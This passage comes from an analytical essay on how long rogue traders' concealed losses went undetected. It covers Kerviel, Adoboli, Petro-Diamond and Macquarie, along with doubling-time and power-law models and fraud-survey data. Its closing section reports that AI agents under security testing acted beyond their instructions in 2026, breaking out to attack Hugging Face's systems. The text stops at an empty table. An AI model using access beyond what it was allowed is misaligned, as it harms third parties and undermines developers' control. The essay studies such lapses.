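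This evidence shows the bank had the information, but it is weaker proof that any manager understood it. Employees who looked at one part of Kerviel's trading had reason to think they were seeing a booking error. The inspectors' account, in which separate departments failed to share what they knew, explains the 74 alerts at least as well as an agreement to stay silent does.

The bank had a financial reason to prefer that account. French tax law let it deduct the loss only if its controls were not to blame, and the state gave back about €2.2 billion, which reduced the loss after tax to about €2.7 billion. The first €1.7 billion came in March 2008, two months before the inspectors finished their report. The bank denied knowing of the working paper and accused the media of harassing it on Kerviel's behalf. Its inspectors nevertheless listed supervisory failures at length, which did not help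 its tax claim. In July 2008 the French banking regulator fined the bank €4 million for failures in its controls.

### The courts

A Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel in October 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the entire loss (Cour d'appel de Paris, *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel*, 2012). The appeal judges upheld the verdict in October 2012. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation confirmed the conviction but overturned the order to repay (Mediapart, *SocGen ex-trader Kerviel faces prison after losing appeal*). Le Club des juristes (2016), a French legal think tank, explains that the Paris judges had found serious faults at the bank but ignored them when setting the damages.

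In September 2016, the court in Versailles ruled that Kerviel was only "partially responsible" and cut the damages to €1 million, about one five-thousandth of the loss. The judges called the bank's checks "woefully inadequate", according to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016). They also found that the failures had delayed detection and that managers had chosen to favour risk-taking for the sake of profit, according to passages Kerviel's lawyers quoted in a later appeal. The ruling prompted a demand that the bank give back its tax relief, Orange reported in *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility*.

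In June 2016 a labour tribunal found that the bank had dismissed Kerviel too late and awarded him €455,500. French employment law gives an employer two months to act after learning of misconduct, so the finding implied that the bank had known earlier. A Paris appeal court reversed the ruling in December 2018 and rejected the idea that the bank had known about his positions, according to Bloomberg's *Kerviel, Who Lost $5.6 Billion Trading, Loses $520,000 Case*. Three months earlier, a judicial commission had refused him a retrial. Arab News' *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel loses bid for retrial* (2018) quotes the bank's lawyer as saying that the commission had found "nothing new".

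In the latest ruling, on 17 March 2021, the Cour de cassation rejected Kerviel's appeal in the employment case. The judges reasoned that his conviction for breach of trust rested on the finding that he had hidden his trading from the bank, and that the employment courts had to accept this finding because it was final. They also upheld his dismissal for serious misconduct, despite the bank's grave control failures.

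The ruling settles the legal question but adds no evidence on the factual one, because the employment judges could not reassess the alerts and margin calls. The appeal judgment they upheld dates the end of the concealment to 18 January 2008, when Kerviel sent his last forged e-mails. The bank learned that the trades were false only the next day, in the telephone call.

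## UBS and later cases, 2008–2026

Kweku Adoboli hid trades at the London branch of UBS for two years and nine months, about as long as Leeson and Kerviel had hidden theirs. No one could later prove that his hidden trading lost the bank money for most of that time, but in the last three and a half months it lost $2.3 billion. UBS had examined its exposure to rogue trading a few months before he began, and did so again while he was hiding trades.

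### Two reviews of the risk

In July 2008, prompted by the Kerviel affair, UBS's operational risk staff assessed how easily unauthorised trading could cause the bank a large loss. They accepted that no bank could prevent such trading entirely, but found no evidence of weak controls that a trader could systematically exploit "over an extended period", according to the FSA. Adoboli's concealment dates from December 2008, five months later. The BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* reports that the criminal charges went back to October 2008, which would make the detection lag two years and eleven months.

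The reviewers did find that reports of cancelled and amended trades were a poor guide to unusual trading, that supervisors lacked useful information, and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. Adoboli worked on the desk for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that investors buy and sell like shares. The reviewers also suggested a separate look at the controls on ETFs because that business was especially complex.

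The FSA saw the findings and was satisfied with the bank's plans. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that UBS had dealt with the weaknesses. The bank had installed a computer system to alert supervisors to unusual trades and had trained its control staff. It had also decided against an ETF review, because its internal auditors had recently covered the desk. By then Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years. The FSA describes both the original review and the follow-up as assessments of controls. A search for false trades in December 2010 might have found some.

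In June 2010 the internal auditors also reported that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed and that the bank had no effective way of handing over supervision during an absence. They rated these problems as medium risk, which kept them from the board's committees and allowed the auditors to close them on documentary evidence, without testing the repairs. In July 2011 they found a more serious gap in the data feeding the alert system. The deadline they gave managers to fix it, 31 December, fell 108 days after Adoboli confessed.

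### The profitable years

Adoboli joined UBS in 2003 and became a trader in 2006. The FSA gives no yearly positions or results for his hidden trading before 2011, and says only that the amounts were much lower than in the final summer. The trial judge, Keith (2012), told Adoboli in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* that his earlier trading "did not result in any provable loss to the bank", but that the jury's verdict meant it had been fraudulent from the outset.

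Adoboli's rule-breaking may have been lucrative. Prosecutors said he had earned $90 million for UBS and its clients by May 2011, and that his bonus rose from £15,000 in 2008 to £250,000 in 2010, according to Rappler. The bank also accepted him onto a junior management programme. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, criticised that decision in *UBS trading losses in London* (2012) because he had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules.

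Adoboli kept some of his profits undeclared in a fund he called the "umbrella" and released money from it when the desk had a bad day. The fund worked more like savings, whereas Kerviel hid a profit because he could not explain it.

At least one colleague knew about the fund. In 2014 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), banned John Hughes, the most senior trader on the desk, from the industry. Hughes had learned of the fund on 20 January 2011, nearly eight months before the bank discovered the losses. He said he felt "a bit sick" at first, but within three weeks he supported the idea. He later suggested how to divide the day's profits between the fund and the official results, and in April he asked for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. He admitted he had been "lying every day" to managers.

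Hughes's part in the scheme weakens the idea that concealment is more likely to fail once colleagues can see it. At NAB a colleague exposed the four traders, but Hughes shared in the benefits and expected to lose his job if UBS found out. The FCA's findings against him concern the hidden fund and do not establish that he knew how large Adoboli's positions became that summer.

How much the managers knew is less clear. Adoboli told the jury that his senior managers knew what he was doing and encouraged him to take risks. His solicitors claimed at trial that everyone on the desk and various other staff knew, to different degrees, about positions and profits held off the books, according to Bark & Co's *R v Kweku Adoboli*. Hughes's admissions support part of that claim. But he believed that nobody above him with responsibility for the desk knew about the umbrella, and he could have spread the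 blame by saying otherwise. Keith accepted that someone had persuaded Adoboli to bet on a rising market against his own judgement, but a colleague could have done that without knowing about the false entries.

The UBS desk recorded revenue of $9 million in the whole of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase, because the desk had moved to a new division with higher risk limits, but revenue rose several times faster than the limits. The FSA found that neither the desk's managers nor the finance staff who checked its results asked for a detailed explanation.

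### From $200 million to $11.8 billion

After the move to the new division in April 2011, Adoboli's supervisor was in New York, whereas the previous one had sat near him in London. UBS set the desk's limits at $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day, measured by how much the desk stood to gain or lose when the market moved. Reports of cancelled, amended and late ETF trades still went to the old supervisor. FINMA found that he received and acknowledged warnings about the desk, although it was no longer his job to act on them.

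The FSA dates the main period of unauthorised trading from 1 June, about two months after the move. Kerviel also began taking very large positions soon after his manager left. The London supervisor's departure may have let the positions grow, but it can't explain the earlier concealment, because he had already missed Adoboli's false entries for more than two years while sitting close by.

Adoboli mostly traded futures on American, German and other European share indices. In June or July he told his New York manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million, at least four times the overnight limit. The manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission.

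Keith said that at the peak Adoboli put the bank at risk of losing $11.8 billion. This was probably the size of his unhedged position, since an index future loses its whole face value only if the index falls to zero. If so, the position was 236 times the overnight limit, and each 1 per cent fall in the market cost UBS $118 million. Keith said that Adoboli then took "larger and larger positions" in a desperate attempt to win back his losses, much as Leeson had.

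Keith did not date the peak, so the growth rate is only a rough estimate. The desk broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. The rise from a $200 million position in those weeks to $11.8 billion is 59-fold, or nearly six doublings. If the peak came on 14 September, the last possible day, the exposure doubled every 10 to 14 days. An earlier peak would mean faster growth. But Adoboli may already have been hiding far more than the $200 million he admitted to, which would mean slower growth.

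### August 2011

Staff at UBS saw a great deal of evidence that summer, mostly in the form of "breaks", the bank's word for differences between two sets of records that ought to match. From June the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion, according to FINMA.

| Date in 2011 | Days before discovery | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June–15 July | 83–61 | The desk breaks its limits four times | Managers take no specific action on two of the breaches |
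| 8 August | 37 | Staff find futures trades that the desk recorded late | The supervisor says Adoboli will correct them that day |
| 11 August | 34 | A difference of CHF 209 million is still open when the July month-end check closes | Staff refer it to senior managers on 19 August |
| 19 August | 26 | Staff report trades with no matching entry | Managers call the practice unacceptable but do not investigate properly |
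| 24 August | 21 | A finance committee discusses the CHF 209 million | The committee decides that no money is at risk |
| 31 August | 14 | Adoboli clears the difference | Operations staff confirm the next day that the positions balance |

The desk had always produced many breaks, which protected him because junior staff expected more of them and did not investigate. The operations staff who dealt with the breaks saw their job as helping traders, and some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves.

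The alert system that UBS installed after the 2008 review did not help either. Its report on late and altered futures trades did not work until 26 August. For the remaining 19 days, the system sent the report only to the desk's traders, whose own trades it covered. FINMA adds that another important control report did not appear for several months and that nobody noticed.

The hidden loss in August can be estimated from Adoboli's requests to suspend losses. If a trader said a loss in the system was a booking error, UBS finance staff could suspend it, which meant leaving it out of the reported result until the trader corrected it. Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion during August, and finance staff accepted them without challenge until 18 August. The FSA found that a junior employee had neither questioned the requests properly nor told anyone senior.

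The $1.6 billion is the total of a month of requests, some of which may have covered the same loss more than once, so it is not the balance on any given day. FINMA reports that Adoboli also persuaded finance staff in August that $1 billion of losses shown in the trading systems were mistakes. These figures suggest a true loss of between $1 billion and $1.6 billion by the second half of August. If so, a committee that had reached the right answer on 24 August could have saved UBS between $700 million and $1.3 billion, less the cost of closing the positions.

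Rusnak and Leeson kept their losses out of the accounts their managers read. In August 2011, UBS's trading systems showed a $1 billion loss, and Adoboli needed only to persuade a few people that it was an error. This gave him considerable freedom, even though he did not keep the bank's records himself.

According to UBS (2011), he eventually admitted to the unauthorised trading on 14 September, after questions from control staff who were reviewing his positions. The bank announced the discovery the next day and gave the loss as $2.3 billion on 18 September, once it had covered the remaining risk. Neither the bank nor the regulators said how much of the loss arose in the four days after his admission. The judge's figure, $2.25 billion, is the same sum before rounding.

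FINMA concluded that UBS would have caught Adoboli sooner with better controls. The evidence from August supports this conclusion for the last few weeks and the largest part of the loss. It is less clear how much sooner the bank would have caught him in 2009 or 2010, when the amounts were small and the trades apparently did no damage.

### Petro-Diamond and Macquarie

Petro-Diamond Singapore, an oil-trading subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsubishi Corporation, lost about $320 million on one trader's bets in 2019. According to Mitsubishi, he had been taking unauthorised positions in oil derivatives since January and recording them as hedges for customers' business. Oil prices fell from July and the positions lost heavily. Colleagues looked into the losses in mid-August, while he was away from work, and found the false records. His trading had gone undetected for about seven months, and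 most of the loss probably arose in the last six weeks of that period. Mitsubishi announced the loss on 20 September.

Time away from the desk seems to have exposed the trader at Petro-Diamond, though it had not exposed Rusnak. Losses of that size would have been hard to explain for much longer anyway.

The other case took place at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, where a trader on the metals desk entered more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses. He hid them for about 20 months, from June 2020 to February 2022, and closing the positions cost Macquarie about $58 million. The FCA fined the bank £13 million in November 2024 for the control failures that had allowed the fictitious trades. The loss never threatened Macquarie, so the case has no large-position phase.

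| Case | Concealment began | Discovery | Detection lag | Large-position phase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | December 2008 | 14 September 2011 | 2 years 9 months | 3.5 months | $2.3bn |
| Petro-Diamond | January 2019 | mid-August 2019 | about 7 months | about 6 weeks, judged by the loss | about $320m |
| Macquarie | June 2020 | February 2022 | about 20 months | none | about $58m |

Petro-Diamond lost about $45 million a month on average and Macquarie about $3 million. Petro-Diamond's loss was discovered sooner, but Hamanaka's $2.6 billion loss at Sumitomo stayed hidden for about ten years even though it averaged more than $20 million a month.

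### Whether concealments have become shorter

There are good reasons to expect rogue traders to be caught sooner than they once were. Regulators have issued new advice after each scandal. The FSA wrote to firms after the Kerviel affair, and three months after the UBS loss, FINMA's *Unauthorised trading* (2011) set out what the Swiss regulator expected of banks. Banks also have better software than they did in the 1990s.

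However, these changes had no visible effect on how long rogue traders went undetected up to 2011. Barings, NAB, Société Générale and UBS each took between two years and four months and two years and nine months to discover theirs, in cases that came to light between 1995 and 2011. Allfirst took longer than any of them. UBS is the most telling case because it had read the FSA's advice, carried out the review it called for and installed a new system as a result.

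The two cases since then went undetected for less time than any of the seven before them. If detection times had not changed and the cases fell in random order, the two latest of nine would also be the two shortest only one time in 36, or about 3 per cent. Taken alone, that looks like fairly strong evidence that detection has improved.

Macquarie's case is not directly comparable with the seven earlier ones, though, because even the smallest of their losses, NAB's US$277 million, was nearly five times as large. In the 1990s, a bank might well have kept a hidden loss the size of Macquarie's $58 million private, and if small cases tend to be short, counting them only in recent years would make lags appear to fall. Without Macquarie, the only evidence that lags have fallen is that Petro-Diamond was the shortest of eight cases, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Petro-Diamond was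 also an oil trader, not a bank, so its seven-month lag is weak evidence that banks have improved.

Recent cases also leave out concealments that are still running, so the known cases from the past few years are bound to be the shorter ones. The latest discovery among the nine cases counted here was in February 2022. Publication adds to the delay. The FCA's findings on Macquarie, for example, appeared 33 months after the last false trade. A trader who began hiding positions in January 2024 would not be caught until October 2026 if the concealment lasted as long as Adoboli's, or until 2035 if it lasted as long as Iguchi's.

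## Lags and loss growth compared across the cases

Nine cases have dates good enough to compare. The table lists them from the longest detection lag to the shortest, with approximate dollar values at the exchange rates of the time.

| Case | Detection lag | Large-position phase | Final loss | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa | 11 years 1 month | at least 2 years 8 months | $1.1bn | Iguchi confessed |
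| Sumitomo | about 10 years | at least 17 months | $2.6bn | Regulators investigated the copper market, and Sumitomo moved Hamanaka |
| Allfirst | 4 years 1 month to 5 years 1 month | 2 to 3 years | $691m | The back office called the supposed counterparties |
| UBS | 2 years 9 months | 3.5 months | $2.3bn | Adoboli confessed after control staff questioned him |
| Barings | 2 years 7 months | nearly 14 months | £927m ($1.5bn) | Barings ran out of cash and Leeson fled |
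| Société Générale | 2 years 7 months | 10 to 12 months | €4.9bn ($7.2bn) | Managers called the supposed counterparty |
| NAB | 2 years 4 months | about 4 months | A$360m ($277m) | A colleague reported the traders |
| Macquarie | about 20 months | none | $58m | The bank found the fictitious trades |
| Petro-Diamond | about 7 months | about 6 weeks | $320m | Colleagues looked into the losses while the trader was away |

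The Sumitomo entries are the least certain. Hamanaka's lag could be from nearly nine to eleven years. His large-position phase is counted from December 1994, when his contracts already covered 1.2 million tonnes of copper, but his positions may have been dangerous years earlier.

### Lag and loss

Iguchi hid his losses for more than four times as long as Kerviel did but lost less than a sixth as much. In four of the nine cases, the lag was between 28 and 33 months, and the losses ranged from $277 million to $7.2 billion.

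The rank correlation between lag and loss is 0.55 for the nine cases, where 1 means that the two orderings are identical and −1 that they are exactly opposite. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eight. Most of the correlation comes from Macquarie and Petro-Diamond, which have the two shortest lags and two of the three smallest losses. For the other seven cases it is 0.13.

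Early detection may well have limited the losses at Macquarie and Petro-Diamond. Among concealments that lasted more than two years, though, the size of the loss had almost no relation to how long the concealment lasted.

The length of the large-position phase is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. Adoboli's lasted three and a half months, and he lost an average of about $660 million a month. Rusnak lost $601 million in the 25 months between the start of 2000 and his discovery, an average of about $24 million a month.

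### Doubling times

If a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period and rises from A to B in a time t, its doubling time is t × 0.693 ÷ ln(B/A), where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.693 is about ln 2.

Leeson's hidden loss at Barings rose from £23 million to £208 million during 1994. That is a 9.04-fold increase, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 9.04). The rounder figures that Clarke gave Parliament, £20 million and £200 million, give 3.6 months. Over the next 58 days the loss grew 3.98-fold to £827 million, a doubling time of 29 days.

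The table applies the same formula to the other cases. The growth rate g is ln(B/A) divided by the time in years.

| Case and period | What grew | From | To | Time | Doubling time | g per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa, June 1984 to July 1995 | hidden loss | $0.2m | $1.1bn | 133 months | 10.7 months | 0.78 |
| Allfirst, end of 1997 to 8 February 2002 | hidden loss | $29.1m | $691.2m | 49.3 months | 10.8 months | 0.77 |
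| Barings, 1994 | hidden loss | £23m | £208m | 12 months | 3.8 months | 2.2 |
| NAB, 30 September 2003 to 12 January 2004 | hidden loss | A$42m | A$185m | 104 days | 49 days | 5.2 |
| Barings, 1 January to 27 February 1995 | hidden loss | £208m | £827m | 58 days | 29 days | 8.7 |
| Société Générale, 24 January to 19 July 2007 | exposure | €850m | €30bn | 176 days | 34 days | 7.4 |

A trader's loss that grows at a continuous rate of 0.77 a year is 2.2 times its original size after one year. At 7.4 a year, it would be about 1,600 times its original size.

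These are averages, and no trader's losses or positions grew steadily. At its 1998 growth rate, the hidden loss at Allfirst would have doubled in 23 months. The doubling time fell to 11 months in 1999 and 7 months in 2000, then rose to 10 months in 2001. The Irish Times' *Sliding yen spelt the end of run* attributes the growth to Rusnak making ever larger bets to win back his losses. That may be right, but the growth rate fell in 2001 even though he lost more that year than in any earlier year.

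The doubling time also depends on where the measurement starts. Daiwa and Allfirst have almost the same doubling time, but Iguchi's loss at Daiwa doubled more than twelve times from a first loss of $200,000, while Rusnak's at Allfirst doubled fewer than five times from the $29.1 million that the bank recorded for 1997. If Rusnak's first hidden loss was much smaller than that, his true doubling time was shorter.

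The choice of end date affects the doubling time most at Barings, because the £827 million total includes losses from the four days after Leeson fled. If the loss was £600 million on 24 February, as Clarke's first statement implies, the doubling time was 36 days.

### Why exposure is a poor stand-in for loss

The doubling times in the table are for losses, except Kerviel's 34 days, which is for the size of his bets and so is not interchangeable with the others. His index position grew more than sixfold between late January and the end of March 2007 while his cumulative result stayed close to nil.

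The doubling time implied by his position's growth rate rose from 22 days up to the end of February to 28 days in March and 39 days from April to June. His last position, in January 2008, has no meaningful doubling time because he started from zero.

Exposure and loss grow at the same rate only if prices move steadily against the trader. Each day's loss is the exposure multiplied by that day's price move. If the exposure grows at a rate of 7.4 a year and prices move against the trader by 2 per cent a month, or 0.24 a year, the cumulative loss settles at about 3.2 per cent of the exposure (0.24 ÷ 7.4), so the two grow at the same rate. On a €30 billion position, the loss would be roughly €1 billion, about what Kerviel seems to have been hiding in the summer of 2007.

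If prices turn in the trader's favour, the loss can shrink or vanish while the exposure keeps growing. A doubling time for exposure therefore shows how fast the possible loss grew. The actual loss can lag far behind that, or it can jump, as it did when Leeson lost more than £200 million in a single day.

Hidden losses can grow as fast as Kerviel's exposure did, at least briefly. Leeson's losses grew at a rate of 8.7 a year in his last eight weeks, so Kerviel's rate of 7.4 is realistic for fast loss growth over a couple of months. No trader in the nine cases had losses that grew that fast for a whole year.

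### A model of growth and detection

A simple model combines the speed of growth with the speed of detection. A first hidden loss, L₀, grows at a steady rate g, so after a time t it is L₀·e^(gt). The detection rate h is the constant chance per unit of time that the employer discovers a concealment still running. The average lag is then 1/h, which is one year at h = 1 a year and one month at h = 12.

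The chance that the final loss exceeds some amount x follows in three steps:

1. The chance that the concealment is still running after a time t is e^(−ht).
2. The loss reaches x at the time t = ln(x/L₀)/g.
3. The loss exceeds x only if the concealment outlasts that time, so P(loss > x) = e^(−h·ln(x/L₀)/g) = (x/L₀)^(−h/g).

This is a power law, so doubling x multiplies the chance by 2^(−h/g), whether x is a million dollars or a billion. Very large losses are therefore much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

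The average loss comes from multiplying the loss at each moment by the chance of discovery at that moment and adding everything up:

mean loss = ∫ h·e^(−ht) · L₀·e^(gt) dt = L₀·h/(h − g), if h is greater than g.

If h is less than or equal to g, the integral diverges and the mean is infinite, because the loss grows at least as fast as the probability of continued concealment falls.

The same mathematics applies outside fraud. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, showed that any quantity that grows exponentially and stops at a random time has a power-law distribution. They used this result to explain the sizes of cities, the spread of incomes, the number of species in a genus and the frequency of American surnames. For cities, a settlement's age corresponds to the detection lag and its population to the hidden loss.

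Each concealment in the next table starts with a loss of $1 million. The table combines Allfirst's and Kerviel's growth rates with average lags of one month and one year.

| Growth rate | Average lag | h/g | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of more than $10m | Chance of more than $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 a year | one month | 15.6 | $1.05m | $1.07m | practically nil | practically nil |
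| 0.77 a year | one year | 1.3 | $1.7m | $4.3m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 7.4 a year | one month | 1.6 | $1.5m | $2.6m | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| 7.4 a year | one year | 0.14 | $169m | no finite value | 73% | 54% |

The shape of the distribution depends only on the ratio of the detection rate h to the growth rate g. Slow growth with an average lag of a year is about as dangerous as growth almost ten times as fast with an average lag of a month. An employer that cuts the average lag from a year to a month gains little if the loss grows slowly, because the mean loss was only $4.3 million even with the longer lag. If the loss grows fast, the same cut reduces the chance of losing more than $100 million from 54 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

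The mean loss stays finite only if the average lag is shorter than 1/g, where g is the growth rate of the loss. This limit is 1.44 times the doubling time. It is almost 16 months at Allfirst's growth rate, 49 days at Kerviel's, and 42 days at the rate Leeson's loss grew in early 1995.

If the average lag is one year, about one concealment in seven lasts more than two years. At a growth rate of 7.4 a year, a loss of $1 million would by then have grown to $2.7 trillion, which no bank could fund. The lack of a finite average loss therefore means that something other than the detection rate has to stop the growth.

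Reed and Hughes also analysed random growth, in which the quantity fluctuates around an average trend. The largest values still follow a power law, and the mean is still finite if h is greater than the average growth rate, but extreme values are more common. With average growth of 0.77 a year, an average lag of one year and annual volatility of 100 per cent, the exponent falls from 1.30 to 1.17. Random growth describes trading better than steady growth does, but it still can't describe a trader who wins back all the losses and goes into profit.

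### A detection rate that rises with the loss

Larger losses and positions should be easier to notice, and in several cases they did attract more questions. The Ludwig report describes roughly one round of questions about Rusnak's trading in 1999, three in 2000 and five in 2001, though another reader might divide the episodes differently. His hidden loss rose from $90 million to $674 million between 1999 and 2001.

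Société Générale's inspectors identified seven forged e-mails that Kerviel used to answer queries. Five are dated between April and June 2007, when his position grew from €5.6 billion to €28 billion, and the other two are from his last two days. The inspectors found none from 2005 or 2006, when his positions were small. He evidently had to work harder to explain himself as his positions grew.

But asking more questions did not lead to proportionately more discoveries. None of the nine rounds of questions at Allfirst between 1999 and 2001 exposed Rusnak at the time, although the last, in December 2001, helped to expose him eight weeks later. From mid-June 2001 Cronin received daily reports of Rusnak's turnover. On some days it was nearly $4 billion, more than 20 times the average Cronin had given AIB in May. He waited about seven months before deciding to close the positions.

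At Société Générale, the inspectors counted 1,071 false entries, about 27 for each alert directly linked to the fraud. Nearly all of those alerts ended with an explanation or correction from Kerviel. The detection rate therefore depends on how often people question a trader and how often they check the answer with someone else. The fraud's size seems to have increased the number of questions much more than the number of independent checks.

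The model can include a rising detection rate. Suppose the rate is h for a small loss and rises by k for every extra dollar. The chance of losing more than x becomes

P(loss > x) = (x/L₀)^(−h/g) × e^(−k(x − L₀)/g).

The extra factor eventually shrinks faster than any power of x, so the mean is finite however fast the loss grows. In the worst row of the table, for example, the growth rate is 7.4 a year and the detection rate starts at one a year. If the detection rate rises by one a year for every additional $100 million lost, an employer with $1 billion missing takes about a month, on average, to find out.

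The chance of a loss above $1 billion then falls from 39 to 10 per cent, and the mean loss becomes about $330 million. The chance of a loss above $100 million falls less, from 54 to 47 per cent. Controls that react only to very large losses therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes but do little to prevent smaller but still serious losses.

### Limits on the money

A trader has to fund his losses, and at some point the money runs out. Leeson's concealment ended that way, and by then his loss was well over twice his bank's capital.

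A limit on what the firm can fund matters most when the loss grows quickly. A $1 billion limit gives the worst row of the table a mean loss of about $450 million, and a $2 billion limit gives it about $830 million. The mean almost doubles because so many of these concealments would run until the cash is gone. For a loss growing at 0.77 a year, with the same average lag, the same increase in funding raises the mean only from $3.9 million to $4.0 million.

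Exponential growth also does not fit some cases, such as Iguchi's later losses at Daiwa. If a trader loses a constant amount c a year and is detected at a constant rate h, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−hx/c) and the mean loss is c/h, which is always finite. At $100 million a year and an average lag of one year, the mean loss is $100 million and the chance of exceeding $1 billion is about one in 22,000. Iguchi's losses passed $1 billion because he concealed them for eleven years.

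Losses that grow exponentially at first may grow more steadily once a trader reaches the limit of his funding or of the market he trades in. Allfirst's slower proportional growth in 2001 is consistent with that, since Rusnak could no longer use the bank's own money as freely, but this is only one year's figure.

### Pauses and recoveries

The NAB desk and Kerviel each cleared their hidden losses at least once, and Rusnak won back part of his in late 1999.

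After a full recovery the growth has to start again from a small amount, while the detection lag keeps running. If traders return to L₀ at random moments, r times a year on average, the loss depends on the time since the last return. For that time to exceed t, the trader must have escaped detection for at least t and must have had no recovery in the last t. The chance of both is e^(−(h + r)t), so the formula becomes

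P(loss > x) = (x/L₀)^(−(h + r)/g).

One recovery a year would reduce the chance of losing more than $100 million in the worst row from 54 to 29 per cent. The mean would still be infinite, because h + r would be 2, below the growth rate of 7.4.

Recoveries help explain why long lags did not bring large losses. Kerviel's lag was two years and seven months, but he took only 18 days to build the position that produced his loss. At NAB, the last recovery came less than 15 months before the discovery, and nearly all of the loss arose in the final four and a half months.

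### How fame selects the cases

The known cases are skewed towards large losses, which in the model can badly distort the average lag. Suppose that hidden losses start at $1 million and grow at a continuous rate of 7.4 a year, that employers find them after three months on average, and that the press reports only losses above $100 million. A loss takes seven and a half months to grow that large, and only one concealment in twelve lasts that long.

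If the detection rate is constant, a concealment that has survived seven and a half months will last another three on average, because it is no easier to find than a new one. The famous cases therefore have an average lag of ten and a half months, three and a half times the average for all concealments. If losses grew at 0.77 a year instead, they would take six years to reach $100 million. Almost no concealment would last that long, so the press would report almost exclusively on cases with faster-growing losses.

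The nine real lags average about 51 months. With a constant detection rate and the same average, about three of the nine would be shorter than 20 months, but only Petro-Diamond's clearly was. Nine cases are too few to prove anything, but this kind of selection would produce a shortage of short lags.

Taken at face value, an average of 51 months implies a detection rate of 0.24 a year. Every growth rate in the doubling-time table is higher, so the model would give an infinite mean loss for every case there. This result reflects the sample more than trading in general.

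### The wider record of workplace fraud

A much larger sample exists for fraud at work. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have handled. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. Nine in ten cases involved theft or misuse of assets, so most offenders were taking money, whereas a rogue trader usually loses it.

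The cases lasted a median of 12 months and had a median loss of $104,000. The mean loss was $1,457,000, 14 times the median, because a fifth of the cases cost $1 million or more. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of the survey, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds found within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. A third of the frauds lasted less than six months, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years.

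These durations fit a constant detection rate quite well. A median of 12 months implies a rate of 0.69 a year and an average lag of about 17 months. At that rate, 29 per cent of frauds would end within six months and 3 per cent would last more than five years, compared with the observed 33 and 5 per cent. The small excess at both ends would be expected if some frauds are easier to find than others.

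Longer ordinary frauds did have larger losses, with a median 28 times as high in the longest group as in the shortest. That doesn't establish that the losses compounded, because under the same constant detection rate, the typical fraud would have lasted about 2.7 months in the shortest group and about six years in the longest, which is 26 times as long.

A thief who takes around $15,000 a month would produce nearly the same figures, as would a loss that grows at 0.58 a year, doubling every 14 months. The two explanations differ in the middle, where steady theft would give a loss of about $180,000 after 12 months and compounding would give about $62,000. The survey's overall median of $104,000 lies between them and favours neither.

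The comparison is also between different people's frauds rather than stages of the same fraud. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, and ordinary employees $50,000. If senior people are harder to catch and can take more, long frauds would be larger even if no individual fraud grew.

The spread of the losses supports the same conclusion. Half the cases cost more than $104,000 and a quarter cost more than $600,000, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.4. With a detection rate of 0.69 a year, losses would have to grow at a rate of about 1.7 a year to produce that spread, three times the rate estimated from the figures by duration. Much of the difference between small and large frauds must therefore come from who commits them and how much money is within reach, factors the model leaves out.

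ACFE acknowledges that its sample does not represent all fraud. Members choose which cases to submit, and nobody can submit a fraud that is still hidden. But the sample depends far less on spectacular losses than the list of rogue traders does. Eight of the nine traders went undetected for longer than the survey's median of 12 months. At least two of the nine (22 per cent), Iguchi and Hamanaka, lasted more than five years, and Rusnak may have too. Only 5 per cent of the surveyed frauds lasted that long.

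The survey is also better evidence on whether employers now find fraud faster. The median duration of a fraud fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 16, then 14, then 12 in the 2022 edition, and has stayed at 12 since. In the model, this means the detection rate rose from 0.46 to 0.69 a year. It is unknown whether trading desks improved as much.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in the survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Of the nine cases here, only the NAB traders were clearly caught through a colleague's tip. Tips may be rarer on trading floors, where few people can recognise a false position. The difference may also reflect selection, because a trader whose colleague reports him in the first few months is unlikely to lose enough to become famous.

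## How long AI agents' unauthorised actions went unnoticed in 2025 and 2026

The rogue traders hid what they did, and their employers took between seven months and eleven years to find out. In 2026, AI agents also acted outside their instructions on several occasions. Most hid very little, but their developers still took up to about two months to notice.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or searching the web, with little human involvement. This section treats its developer, the company that built and ran it, as the equivalent of a trader's employer. The detection lag runs from the agent's first unauthorised act, hidden or not, to the day the developer understood what had happened. Every dated incident below began in 2026, and all of them happened while a developer was training or testing a model.

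### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

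OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The detection lag varies by a factor of ten depending on which act it is measured from, much as it does for UBS. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

| First act counted | Date in 2026 | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
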